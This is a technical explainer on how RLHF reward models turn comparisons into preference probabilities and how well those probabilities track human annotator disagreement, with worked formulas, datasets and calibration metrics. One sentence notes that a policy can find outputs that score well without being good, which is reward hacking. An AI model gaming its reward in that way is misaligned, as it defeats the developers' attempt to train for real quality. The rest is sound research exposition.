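# Calibration of Reward and Preference Models Against Human Disagreement

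## What a preference probability can mean

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score meant to reflect how much people would prefer that response. AI developers build reward models because nobody can write a formula for tact, clarity or a well-judged refusal, but almost anyone can compare two answers and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and a chatbot learns to write responses that score well. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now one part of a longer training process, which also includes training on example answers and on problems with checkable solutions. Within that process, RLHF deals mostly with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

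Two scores also yield the probability that a person would pick one response over the other. Quite different situations can produce the same probability, so it only sometimes indicates how much people agree. When it does, 0.99 marks a pair of responses that nearly everyone ranks the same way, and 0.55 marks a pair that divides people or answers an unclear request.

### From comparisons to scores

An annotator compares two or more responses to a prompt and marks which is better. The rating scale partly determines what the data can show. Lambert describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from early RLHF work that has no midpoint and so doesn't allow ties. The researchers who used the eight-point scale still reduced each rating to "A" or "B" before training.

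*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt for OpenAI's InstructGPT. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The contractors were instructed to infer what the user meant and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, so some of the most ambiguous requests probably never reached the reward model. Even so, the contractors who labelled the training data agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, a rate the researchers considered high.

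The reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer that outputs one number. A rule from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, links the numbers to people's choices. For a prompt $x$ and responses A and B with scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, it sets

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B \mid x) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The difference $r_A - r_B$ is the reward margin. A margin of 1.4 gives a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-1.4}) \approx 0.80$ that A is preferred, or odds of about four to one. The probability depends only on the margin, so scores of 5.0 and 3.6 give the same probability as scores of −1.0 and −2.4.

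Training adjusts the network's weights to make the labels in the data as probable as possible, by minimizing a loss that for each pair is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. At a margin of 1.4, the loss is 0.22 if the annotator picked A and 1.62 if the annotator picked B. Suppose 100 annotators label this pair and 80 pick A. The margin with the lowest average loss is ln 4, about 1.39. A margin of 3 would reduce the loss on the 80 labels for A but increase it by more on the other 20, so the average would rise from 0.50 to 0.65. With many labels on one pair, the best-fitting probability that an annotator picks A is therefore the share of labels for A. Most pairs have only a few labels, though, so the network has to extrapolate from similar pairs.

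Using this formula does not require believing that people have scores in their heads. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents it as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process, not as a claim that human values are literally scalar or logistic.

Developers then use the scores to improve the outputs of a language model, called the policy. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The InstructGPT team added a penalty for moving far from the starting model, since a policy can otherwise find outputs that score well without being good. Best-of-N sampling avoids the compute needed for training. The policy writes N responses, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Developers can use either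 method without deciding what a probability of 0.80 means.

### Three situations behind one number

A probability of 0.80 for A can mean that the population is split, with 80% of people always preferring A and 20% always preferring B. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of an assistant for college applicants. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of the customers are well-off and would rather read something else, the 0.80 reflects the mix of customers, and the remaining 20% may depend on that information to afford college.

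A probability of 0.8 for A could also arise without factions, if every person picks A four times in five and B otherwise, depending on attention, mood or which consideration comes to mind.

The third possibility is that the model lacks knowledge. Everyone prefers the same response, and the training data make it 80% likely that this response is A. For example, a model that cannot check arithmetic might compare two solutions to a hard arithmetic problem, only one of them correct. Annotators with an answer key would all choose the correct one. The model's prediction relies on surface features, and responses with A's features won 80% of the time in its training data.

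More questions to people would bring out the differences:

| Situation | 100 people, asked once each | One person, asked twice | Two people, asked once each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split population | About 80 pick A | Same answer both times | Differ 32% of the time |
| Wavering individuals | About 80 pick A | Answers differ 32% of the time | Differ 32% of the time |
| Missing knowledge | All pick A, or all pick B | Same answer both times | Never differ |

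(The 32% is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, the chance that one answer is A and the other B.)

A hundred one-off answers would expose the missing knowledge, but no number of them can tell a split population from wavering individuals. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, proved that when anonymous people each make one forced choice, any test for telling the two cases apart is wrong at least half the time in one of them. Asking the same people again does help. The rate at which people contradict each other, minus the rate at which they contradict themselves, measures lasting differences between people. This difference is 32 points in the split population and zero among the waverers. The proof assumes that a person's two answers are independent given that person's stable tastes, and the paper checks it only on synthetic data. Real people may remember their first answer and repeat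 it, which would make wavering look like a stable preference.

Most populations will be mixtures. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each annotator a separate Bradley–Terry probability and defines the pooled probability as their average. In a group of one hundred, the pooled probability of preferring A is 0.80 if eighty people are certain of A and twenty are certain of B, if everyone is at 0.80, or if fifty people are at 0.95 and fifty are at 0.65.

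Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the variation in the labels that remains however much data of the same kind one collects. Missing knowledge produces epistemic uncertainty, while the split population and the wavering individuals both produce aleatoric uncertainty. Once a model has learned the 80% figure exactly, more labels of that kind cannot improve its estimate.

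*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating uncertainty in reward models, gives the standard way to divide the two:

$$\text{Var}(Y) = \text{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \theta]\big) + \mathbb{E}_\theta\big(\text{Var}[Y \mid \theta]\big)$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if a person picks A and 0 otherwise, and $\theta$ ranges over the settings of the network's weights that remain plausible after training. The first term is the epistemic part of the variance, and the second is the aleatoric part. With a probability of 0.80, the total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If every plausible setting gives A a probability of 0.80, the whole 0.16 is aleatoric. If 80% of the plausible settings give A a probability of 1 and the others give it 0, the whole 0.16 is epistemic. If half give 0.9 and half give 0.7, then 0.01 is epistemic and 0.15 is aleatoric. An ordinary reward model has a single setting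 of its weights, so we cannot tell from its probability how much of the 0.16 is epistemic and how much is aleatoric.

Aleatoric uncertainty cannot be reduced by more data of the same kind, but a different kind of data may reduce it. In the Pell Grant case, another ten thousand anonymous labels would leave the 80–20 split unchanged, while a model that also received each customer's income could predict nearly every choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for information that affects the annotator's choice but is not given to the reward model. Whether uncertainty counts as irreducible therefore depends on what the developer decided to record.

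### Why annotators split

Some disagreement is about taste or values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, took pairs from two preference datasets on which annotators had disagreed and sorted them by cause. Length was the most common cause, appearing in 38% of the sampled pairs from one dataset and 44% from the other. In one pair, the responses to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long, and a reader could reasonably prefer either. Annotators also disagreed over formatting, taste in comic verse, and whether or how to refuse a request.

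Annotators also disagree when a request is ambiguous, though the user could have resolved this kind of disagreement with a sentence of clarification. Ambiguous requests played a part in about a fifth of the pairs in each dataset. In one example, a user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response the chatbot introduced itself as a server in ordinary prose, and in the other it printed a command prompt and waited. The annotators had to guess which the user wanted. The labelling instructions can be ambiguous too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each annotator will answer the same way every time, so asking them twice makes their different interpretations of the word look like a settled difference in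 values.

When two responses are nearly equal in quality, a forced choice makes people pick roughly at random. A probability of 0.50 can therefore mean either that people cannot tell the responses apart or that they are evenly split between firm, opposing preferences. A probability of 0.80 can also include people with no preference. If 60% of people prefer A and the other 40% choose at random, A receives 80% of the choices. By the formula of Saravanan and colleagues, 40% is the largest share of people with no preference that is possible at 0.80, and only an option to call a tie or abstain would reveal that share. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) extends the Bradley–Terry model with a third outcome for ties. Zhang and colleagues excluded near-equal responses from their count by dropping pairs on which every annotator reported a tie or only a slight preference.

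Finally, annotators can make mistakes, such as misreading a response, overlooking an error in it or clicking carelessly. Ghafouri and colleagues found one person who scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They examined 44 cases in which an annotator's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points, and judged that 57% involved no real preference to measure. In another 32%, the annotator seemed to have formed a judgment on the spot, from considerations that could reasonably point either way. These percentages come from the researchers' own classifications of a small, selected set. They also grant that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a weak but real preference, so inconsistency is not always a mistake.

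Annotators' mistakes don't necessarily average out. In a second dataset, of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators rated content about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale than the more consistent half did. Pooling more labels from the same people would not correct a bias of this kind.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement reflects individual leanings rather than annotator error, and their examples are persuasive. Their percentages are rough, since one pair can have several causes of disagreement and the three researchers who cross-checked the sorting agreed only moderately (a kappa of about 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). A larger limitation is that they compared different annotators with one another but never tested whether the same annotator would make the same choice a week later. An annotator may vote for the shorter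 answer because she consistently prefers brevity or because she was impatient that afternoon, and we cannot tell which from the vote alone. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had already reported significant disagreement even between labellers who understood the task in a similar way and were trying to be consistent.

### Calibration to a stated outcome

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days for which she gave an 80% chance of rain. Likewise, a reward model is well calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. But "people preferred A," unlike "it rained," can mean more than one thing. Researchers can test the probability against the next label a random annotator gives, or against the preference share, the fraction of a specified population that would prefer A. They can also check whether a model's estimate of its own uncertainty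 matches how wrong it turns out to be.

A model can be calibrated to the next label and still be wrong about preference shares, the proportions of people who prefer each response. For example, a model might give response A a probability of 0.80 in each of 100 pairs. If people split 80 to 20 in favour of A on every pair, 0.80 is exactly right for each. If people are instead unanimous on every pair, for A on 80 pairs and for B on 20, the model's probability is off by 0.2 on the 80 and by 0.8 on the 20, an average of 0.32, and it implies disagreement where there is none. One label drawn per pair would favour A about 80 times in both cases, so the model is perfectly calibrated to the next label. Averaging the shares over all the pairs would hide the error, because the average is 0.80 in both cases. Detecting it requires comparing predicted and actual shares pair by pair, with several labels on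 each pair.

The choice of outcome reflects a view of what disagreement is. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) observes that standard RLHF implicitly treats people's differing answers as noisy estimates of one true preference. The paper's own method instead predicts the spread of human judgments.

A reward model can be well calibrated to human labels even when its uncertainty estimates are an unreliable guide to its own errors. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, trained reward models on comparisons of summaries and found that the predicted probabilities matched human labels well. They then estimated epistemic uncertainty from the spread among several such models and tested the estimate on synthetic labels whose true probabilities they knew. Its rank correlation with the actual error never exceeded 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect ordering.

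The reason for a preference probability of 0.80 matters if a system is meant to defer, that is, to ask first or hand the decision to someone else when it is unsure what people want. If the 0.80 comes from missing knowledge, a better-informed evaluator can supply the answer. If the request was ambiguous, the user can clarify it. If people have a lasting disagreement over values, more expertise will not resolve it, and someone has to decide whether to follow the majority or tailor the response to the person asking. If the responses are about equally good, asking mostly wastes the user's time. A rule that defers whenever the probability falls below 0.85 would treat all four cases alike.

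## How disagreement is measured and confidence is scored

To test whether a model's confidence follows human disagreement, researchers need pairs of responses that several people have judged independently, and such pairs are scarce. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that two well-known preference datasets, Anthropic's HH and the value-focused PRISM, have one annotator per prompt. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have three to five annotators per pair, but their creators had published only aggregated labels before Zhang and colleagues released the individual votes.

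### Contested pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2

MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses, each labeled by four annotators. Two are ordinary crowdworkers and two are screened experts (Jha, 2026, *Whose Gold?*). Each annotator picked a response or called a tie, and marked any preference as slight or significant.

HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. The annotators gave each response its own helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues derived preferences from the scores. A gap of one point counts as a slight preference, and a gap of two or more as a significant one. The original public release leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so it lacks much of the data needed to study disagreement.

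Zhang and colleagues count a pair as contested if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless every vote was a tie or a slight preference. A 3–1 vote can therefore count as contested, just like a 2–2 vote. By this rule, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 are contested. If both sides must include a significant preference, the shares fall to 11% and 15%, which makes HelpSteer2 the more divided dataset. The reversal may come from the rating methods. HelpSteer2 annotators score each response separately, and a two-point gap between scores is probably easier to produce than the deliberate verdict of "significantly better" that MultiPref requires.

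The researchers also report a quadratic weighted kappa, which measures agreement across a whole dataset:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is how often one annotator gives label $i$ while another gives label $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is how often that would happen if they used each label as often as they do now but assigned labels to pairs at random. Squaring the distance makes opposite strong preferences count far more than neighbouring labels. Kappa is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so the average squared distance between two annotators' labels is 73% and 61%, respectively, of what random assignment would produce. The same kappa can result from mild disagreement on every pair or complete disagreement on a few.

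To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues developed ten categories from a working set of 100 contested pairs from each dataset:

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
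| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying versus refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to about 160%, so a typical pair has more than one cause. Making all responses equally long would not necessarily settle 38% of the disputes in MultiPref, because many of those pairs may also differ in format or complexity. The frequencies also depend on the prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, which probably explains why safety disputes are common there and absent from the HelpSteer2 sample.

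With 100 examples, a category at 20% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. Sorting the pairs also took judgment. The three researchers who cross-checked the categories had moderate agreement by kappa, which here counts only exact matches between their lists of causes. Krippendorff's alpha, which here gives partial credit for overlapping lists, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2.

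### What a few votes can show

If 80% of people prefer response A to response B, four randomly chosen annotators will all pick the same response with probability $0.8^4 + 0.2^4 \approx 0.41$. When that happens, the pair looks unanimous even though a fifth of people disagree with the majority.

| Annotators per pair | Unanimous if 80% prefer A | Unanimous if 50% prefer A | Standard error of the vote share at 80% |
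|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52% | 25% | 0.23 |
| 4 | 41% | 13% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 33% | 6% | 0.18 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.2% | 0.13 |
| 25 | 0.4% | almost never | 0.08 |

A small panel can also overstate disagreement. If 95% of people prefer A, four annotators will include at least one dissenter 19% of the time. The variance of a vote share is inversely proportional to the number of votes, so halving the standard error takes four times as many annotators.

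The 39% for MultiPref and the 24% for HelpSteer2 are not directly comparable, because three annotators are less likely than four to include a dissenter, and five are more likely, even if the population is just as divided.

Small panels also make it hard to tell whether two groups want different things. Jha looked at the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The experts and the crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. Chance could produce a similar figure even if expertise made no difference. If all four voters came from one population in which 80% prefer A, and nobody called a tie, the two groups would choose opposite winners in 11% of the cases where each group was unanimous. We would need larger panels from each group to know whether expertise changes what people prefer.

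The two experts who compared each pair of responses in MultiPref disagreed with each other 50.1% of the time, although the dataset's creators had assumed that annotators within a group don't vary. Experts also count for half of any vote share from this dataset, but few real populations of users are half experts. Developers have to decide whose preferences they want to predict before they can call a model's probability right or wrong.

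Averages can hide disagreement between annotator groups. Jha ranked six models by how often annotators preferred their responses, and got the same ranking from experts' votes as from crowdworkers'. He estimates that with ten models, switching groups would change at least one model's rank with probability 0.86.

### Datasets with more annotators

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 votes on each of 500 pairs, ten pairs for each of 50 prompts. The prompts come from Infinity-Chat, their collection of open-ended requests to chatbots, such as writing a metaphor about time. Annotators often disagreed, and on some pairs their votes were spread almost evenly over all the options. Because the researchers chose prompts with no single right answer, the dataset can't show how common disagreement is in ordinary use. It is much better suited to checking a predicted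 preference share, since 25 votes are enough to estimate the share to within about 0.08.

Even with 25 votes, the way researchers summarize them matters. Jiang and colleagues compute a pair's disagreement as

$$1 - \frac{\max(C_1, C_2) + 0.5\,C_{\text{tie}}}{C_{\text{total}}}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ count the votes for each response. If 12 people prefer the first response, 8 prefer the second and 5 call a tie, disagreement is 0.42. If all 25 call a tie, it is 0.5, the same as for an even split between opposing camps. The formula therefore can't separate contested pairs from pairs that everyone considers equal. The researchers also use Shannon entropy, which measures how widely votes spread over the answer options. Entropy is zero for a unanimous tie, but it rises when people agree on the winner and differ only about whether it is slightly or much better.

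*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduced Community Alignment, a far larger dataset with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. At least ten people answered each of 2,582 shared prompts. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, so researchers have less need to guess at motives. But annotators chose only the best of four responses, so the data don't show how they would rank the other three.

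The dataset's creators also found that ordinary sampling from language models produces candidate responses with similar values. They therefore prompted a model to write several responses at once that represent diverse values. People can only disagree about the responses they are shown, so a dataset of near-identical responses will understate how much people's values differ.

The number of annotators needed depends on the test. In simulations, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that comparing two models by mean absolute error on 1,000 items takes at least 25 raters per item to reach significance. For a metric that counts which model wins on each item, more items with fewer raters worked better. More raters are needed if each rater has habits that carry over from item to item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level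 Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that including such habits in the simulation raised the best number of raters for DICES, a dataset of safety ratings of conversations, from 40 to 100.

### Asking the same person twice

Even with 25 votes on a pair, we can't tell whether annotators have a lasting disagreement or waver in their own answers. Telling these apart requires asking the same annotators the same question more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the widely used preference datasets rarely include such repeats.

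*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small study in which ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% where the original preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight. The researchers then tested their models only on strong preferences. With so few judgments, the true overall rate could plausibly be from 57% to 79%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Some of the changed answers may have been "about the same" rather than the other response.

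Participants in the memory study agreed with themselves 68% of the time, and the InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The two tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but people may contradict themselves nearly as often as they contradict one another. The memory study can't settle this, because each participant judged responses to their own queries and nobody else judged the same pairs.

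Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured both kinds of contradiction in people's choices about which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, 82 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, among dozens of others. The researchers shuffled the order of the patients and their characteristics, which made it harder for participants to recognize a pair and repeat an answer from memory.

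Answers to one of these pairs split 52.9% to 47.1% overall, but on average a participant gave their own more frequent answer 86.4% of the time. If everyone had answered at random, this figure would have been about 60%, because even random answers lean slightly to one side.

Two people contradict each other on this pair about 50% of the time. We estimate from the average stability and its spread across participants that one person contradicts themselves roughly 20% of the time. Subtracting the second rate from the first, as Saravanan and colleagues do, leaves about 30 percentage points for lasting differences between people. Most of this split was therefore real disagreement, though a good deal of it was wavering. On the three pairs designed to be uncontroversial, participants were at least 99% stable.

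People may waver more when they compare chatbot responses. This study described each kidney patient with five facts, while two long answers can differ in dozens of ways. Boerstler and colleagues also found that people were less stable on choices they considered difficult.

A person's rating can change with the wording of a question, and repeating the question word for word won't reveal by how much. Ghafouri and colleagues compared 281 pairs of harm ratings, each pair given by the same person to two prompts with the same meaning. In 16.7% of the pairs, the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One annotator rated a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

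### Scores for stated confidence

The scores that researchers use to judge a model's confidence need different kinds of human data. Let $q$ be the model's probability that a person prefers A, $p$ the preference share for A, and $y$ a single label, 1 for A and 0 for B.

**Expected calibration error (ECE)** groups predictions into bins, such as all those between 0.7 and 0.8, and compares the average prediction in each bin with the fraction of labels for A:

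$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\bar{y}_b - \bar{q}_b\big|$$

Expected calibration error needs only one label per pair, but it requires many pairs. With 100 pairs in a bin and a true frequency of 0.75, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.035 between the observed and true frequencies, so even a perfectly calibrated model won't score zero on a small test set. Errors in opposite directions within a bin also cancel out.

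Measured calibration also depends on the type of label. If 80% of people prefer A, the majority of five annotators will choose A 94% of the time. A model that correctly gives A a probability of 0.80 will therefore look underconfident when scored against majority votes.

**The Brier score** is the average of $(q - y)^2$, and lower is better. It also works with one label per pair, and a model minimizes its expected score by giving the true preference share. **Squared error against the preference share** is the average of $(q - p)^2$. The two are related:

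$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(q-p)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big]$$

The last term comes from human disagreement, and no model can reduce it. A Brier score of 0.19 could come from a poor model on easy pairs or an excellent model on divisive ones, so scores from different datasets are hard to compare.

Squared error against the share avoids this problem but requires $p$, which researchers have to estimate from votes. If they compare $q$ with the share among $m$ votes, the expected error increases by $p(1-p)/m$. At an 80–20 split with four votes, even a perfect model would have a measured squared error of 0.04 on average.

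To see how the scores can diverge, suppose that everyone prefers A on half the pairs in a dataset, and that people split evenly on the other half. A model gives 0.75 for every pair. Across the dataset 75% of labels favour A, so its ECE is zero. But the model has no idea which pairs divide people. Compare it with a model that gives 0.95 on the unanimous pairs and 0.65 on the split ones, and with a perfect model:

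| Predictions (unanimous pairs, split pairs) | ECE | Brier score | Squared error against the share | AUROC for contested pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.5 |
| 0.95, 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.1375 | 0.0125 | 1 |
| 1, 0.50 | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 1 |

The constant model scores as well on ECE as the perfect model and better than the model that separates the two groups, but it would be useless for deciding when to ask a user what they want.

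The scores can conflict in the same way in real results. *Judging with Confidence* reports all three. In its results, one adjusted version of the language model Gemma had a slightly lower ECE than another (0.083 against 0.088) but a higher squared error against the preference share (0.084 against 0.076).

**AUROC**, in the last column of the table, is the chance that a random contested pair gets a higher uncertainty score than a random uncontested pair, with ties counting as half. For an ordinary reward model, the uncertainty score is usually how close the probability is to 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model that gave 0.51 to every unanimous pair and 0.50 to every split pair would have a perfect AUROC even though its probabilities for the unanimous pairs were badly wrong.

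AUROC also requires several votes per pair and a rule for what counts as contested, and errors in those labels lower the best possible score. Suppose everyone prefers A on half the pairs and 80% of people prefer A on the rest, and researchers call a pair contested if at least one of four annotators dissents. A model that predicted every preference share exactly would get an AUROC of only 0.85, because many of the 80–20 pairs would be labeled uncontested.

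Ties also complicate measurement. When everyone calls a pair a tie, a small reward margin is the right prediction, so the result can change considerably depending on whether researchers count such pairs as uncontested.

**Rank correlation** measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) correlates the spread of human judgments with the spread of a language-model judge's probabilities to test whether the judge is more uncertain when people disagree more. On 961 comparisons with several human judgments each, the correlations were mostly weak. Coarse data would weaken them even if the judge's uncertainty did follow disagreement, since four votes without ties can only split 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2.

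The other use is to correlate uncertainty with the model's own error, which tests epistemic uncertainty. The error has to be the distance from $q$ to the true share $p$. If researchers use the distance to a single label, contested pairs will have large "errors" under any model. The perfect model in the table would be off by 0.5 on every label from a split pair and by nothing on the others, so its uncertainty would appear to predict its mistakes even though it made none. Gleave and Irving avoided this by using synthetic labels with known probabilities. RewardUQ also scores the intervals that some methods put around a reward.

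Jiang and colleagues use "calibrated" in a different sense from these scores, to describe the correlation between a model's ratings and average human ratings. This correlation would stay the same if the model doubled all its reward margins. They report lower correlations on pairs with high disagreement, but that alone doesn't show that the model handles disagreement badly. Such pairs tend to have similar average ratings, and a narrower range would lower the correlation for any imperfect model.

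### Why one label per pair is not enough

If people split 75 to 25 on every pair, the constant prediction of 0.75 would be exactly right. With one label per pair, its ECE would still be zero and its Brier score would still be 0.1875.

Single labels allow a fair comparison between models. The disagreement term in the Brier score is the same for every model tested on the same pairs, so with enough data the model with the lower score is closer to the preference shares on average. If another model reached 0.125 on these pairs, we would know that the constant model's predictions didn't match the preference shares. We still wouldn't know that the other model had identified where people disagree, since its predictions of 0.50 could also fall on pairs where people all prefer the same response but the model can't predict which one.

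A second label on each pair helps a great deal. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ come from two people chosen independently from the population, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-y_1)(q-y_2)\big] = (q-p)^2$$

so the average of this product estimates the squared error against the preference share without any need to know $p$. For the constant model it would come to 0.0625 in the example and to zero if people split 75 to 25 on every pair. For a fixed budget, two labels on each of 5,000 pairs would therefore be more informative about disagreement than one label on each of 10,000. Two labels still reveal very little about any particular pair, and a researcher who wants to know *which* pairs a model gets wrong needs panels closer to the 25 annotators of Infinity-Chat.

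### Labels from AI models

Language models can supply dozens of votes per pair at little cost. *Judging with Confidence* uses model votes because few datasets have enough human raters. Its targets are the shares of ten votes per pair by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a randomly chosen persona for each vote. The results show that a judge can learn to predict a known distribution, but not that Gemini's votes split on the same pairs as people's would.

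Some evidence suggests that AI labels understate human disagreement. In *TaP* (2025), three doctoral students and several language models judged 300 pairs of responses to Chinese prompts. The models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, much more often than the students did. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) found more mixed results. On ordinary prompts, people agreed with each other 94% of the time and language-model judges 91%. On prompts tailored to a particular user, agreement between people fell to 40%, while the language-model judges agreed every time. The researchers had selected those examples for high consensus, however, so the contrast is probably exaggerated.

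An AI model's repeated answers do not vary as a person's do. In *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), people gave the same answer to duplicate questions in a personality test about 73% of the time, compared with 54% for one version of the language model Qwen and 99% for one version of Gemma. A researcher who used these models' repeated answers to estimate how firmly people hold a preference would underestimate that firmness with Qwen and overestimate it with Gemma.

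A model's votes need to vary on the same pairs as people's, so adding randomness until the overall variation matches wouldn't solve the problem. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) fitted a common preference function to human evaluators and to two language models, and found a remaining error of 1.25 for people, 1.14 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.32 for GPT-4o. By this measure, Llama came closer than GPT-4o to matching human variation, but its preferences were much further from the human ones, with an average squared difference of 5.16 against 0.97 for GPT-4o.

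## What the confidence of a single reward score shows

An ordinary reward model could in principle learn how divided people are, even if each pair of responses in its training data has only one label. This assumes that each label is a random draw from the population, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) state in *How Humans Help LLMs*. The training loss is then lowest when the model's probability that a response is preferred equals the share of people who prefer it. If 60% of people prefer response A, for example, the best reward margin is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With enough labels, a model that could represent every preference share would learn them all.

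### Labels and overfitting

Many developers combine several annotators' votes into one majority label before training. A model trained on these labels learns the probability that a response wins the vote, so larger panels make it more confident even when people disagree just as much. Suppose again that 60% of people prefer A. The majority of five annotators will pick A 68% of the time, the majority of 25 will pick A 85% of the time, and a vote of the whole population would pick A every time.

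Careless annotators have the opposite effect. In the model of Liu and colleagues, an annotator considers a pair properly with probability $\eta$ and otherwise picks at random, so the probability of a label for A is

$$\eta\,p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}$$

where $p$ is the preference share. If annotators guess on a fifth of the pairs, a share of 0.80 shows up in the labels as 0.74, and unanimous agreement shows up as 0.90. A reward model can match these labels perfectly and still overstate how much people disagree.

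Overfitting inflates margins, even on pairs that would have divided a larger panel. If a pair has only one label, the loss on it keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.31 at a margin of 1 to 0.05 at 3 and 0.002 at 6. A large network that passes over the same data many times can memorize the labels and increase these margins without limit. If a pair has votes on both sides, the loss rises again once the margin is too large for the vote share, which prevents this growth.

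### One score for each response

A reward model gives each response a single score, and some sets of preference shares don't fit any scores, even when the labels are perfect. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of people then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts 0.50 for every pair.

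Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when preferences depend on hidden context, such as annotators' incomes, a fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks responses in the order of their Borda counts. A response's Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the average probability that people prefer it to the alternatives. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give each response any score. The proof also uses a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists.

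The reason is fairly simple. Leaving the penalty aside, at the minimum of the loss each response satisfies

$$\sum_b P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sum_b \sigma(r_a - r_b)$$

The left side is the average number of comparisons response $a$ wins if it is compared with each alternative once, and the right side is the number the model predicts. Predicted wins rise with a response's score, so a response with more actual wins must have a higher score.

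In Siththaranjan and colleagues' Pell Grant example, 80% of the admissions assistant's customers prefer other content to information about the grant. With only these two options, the other content has a Borda count of 0.8 against 0.2, and the model scores it higher. The probability of 0.80 is correct, but the ranking ignores how much each group stands to gain. If the information benefited each low-income student by 10 points and annoyed everyone else by 1 point, showing it would produce an average gain of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are. They also warn that following whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, so the Borda ranking isn't always the worse one.

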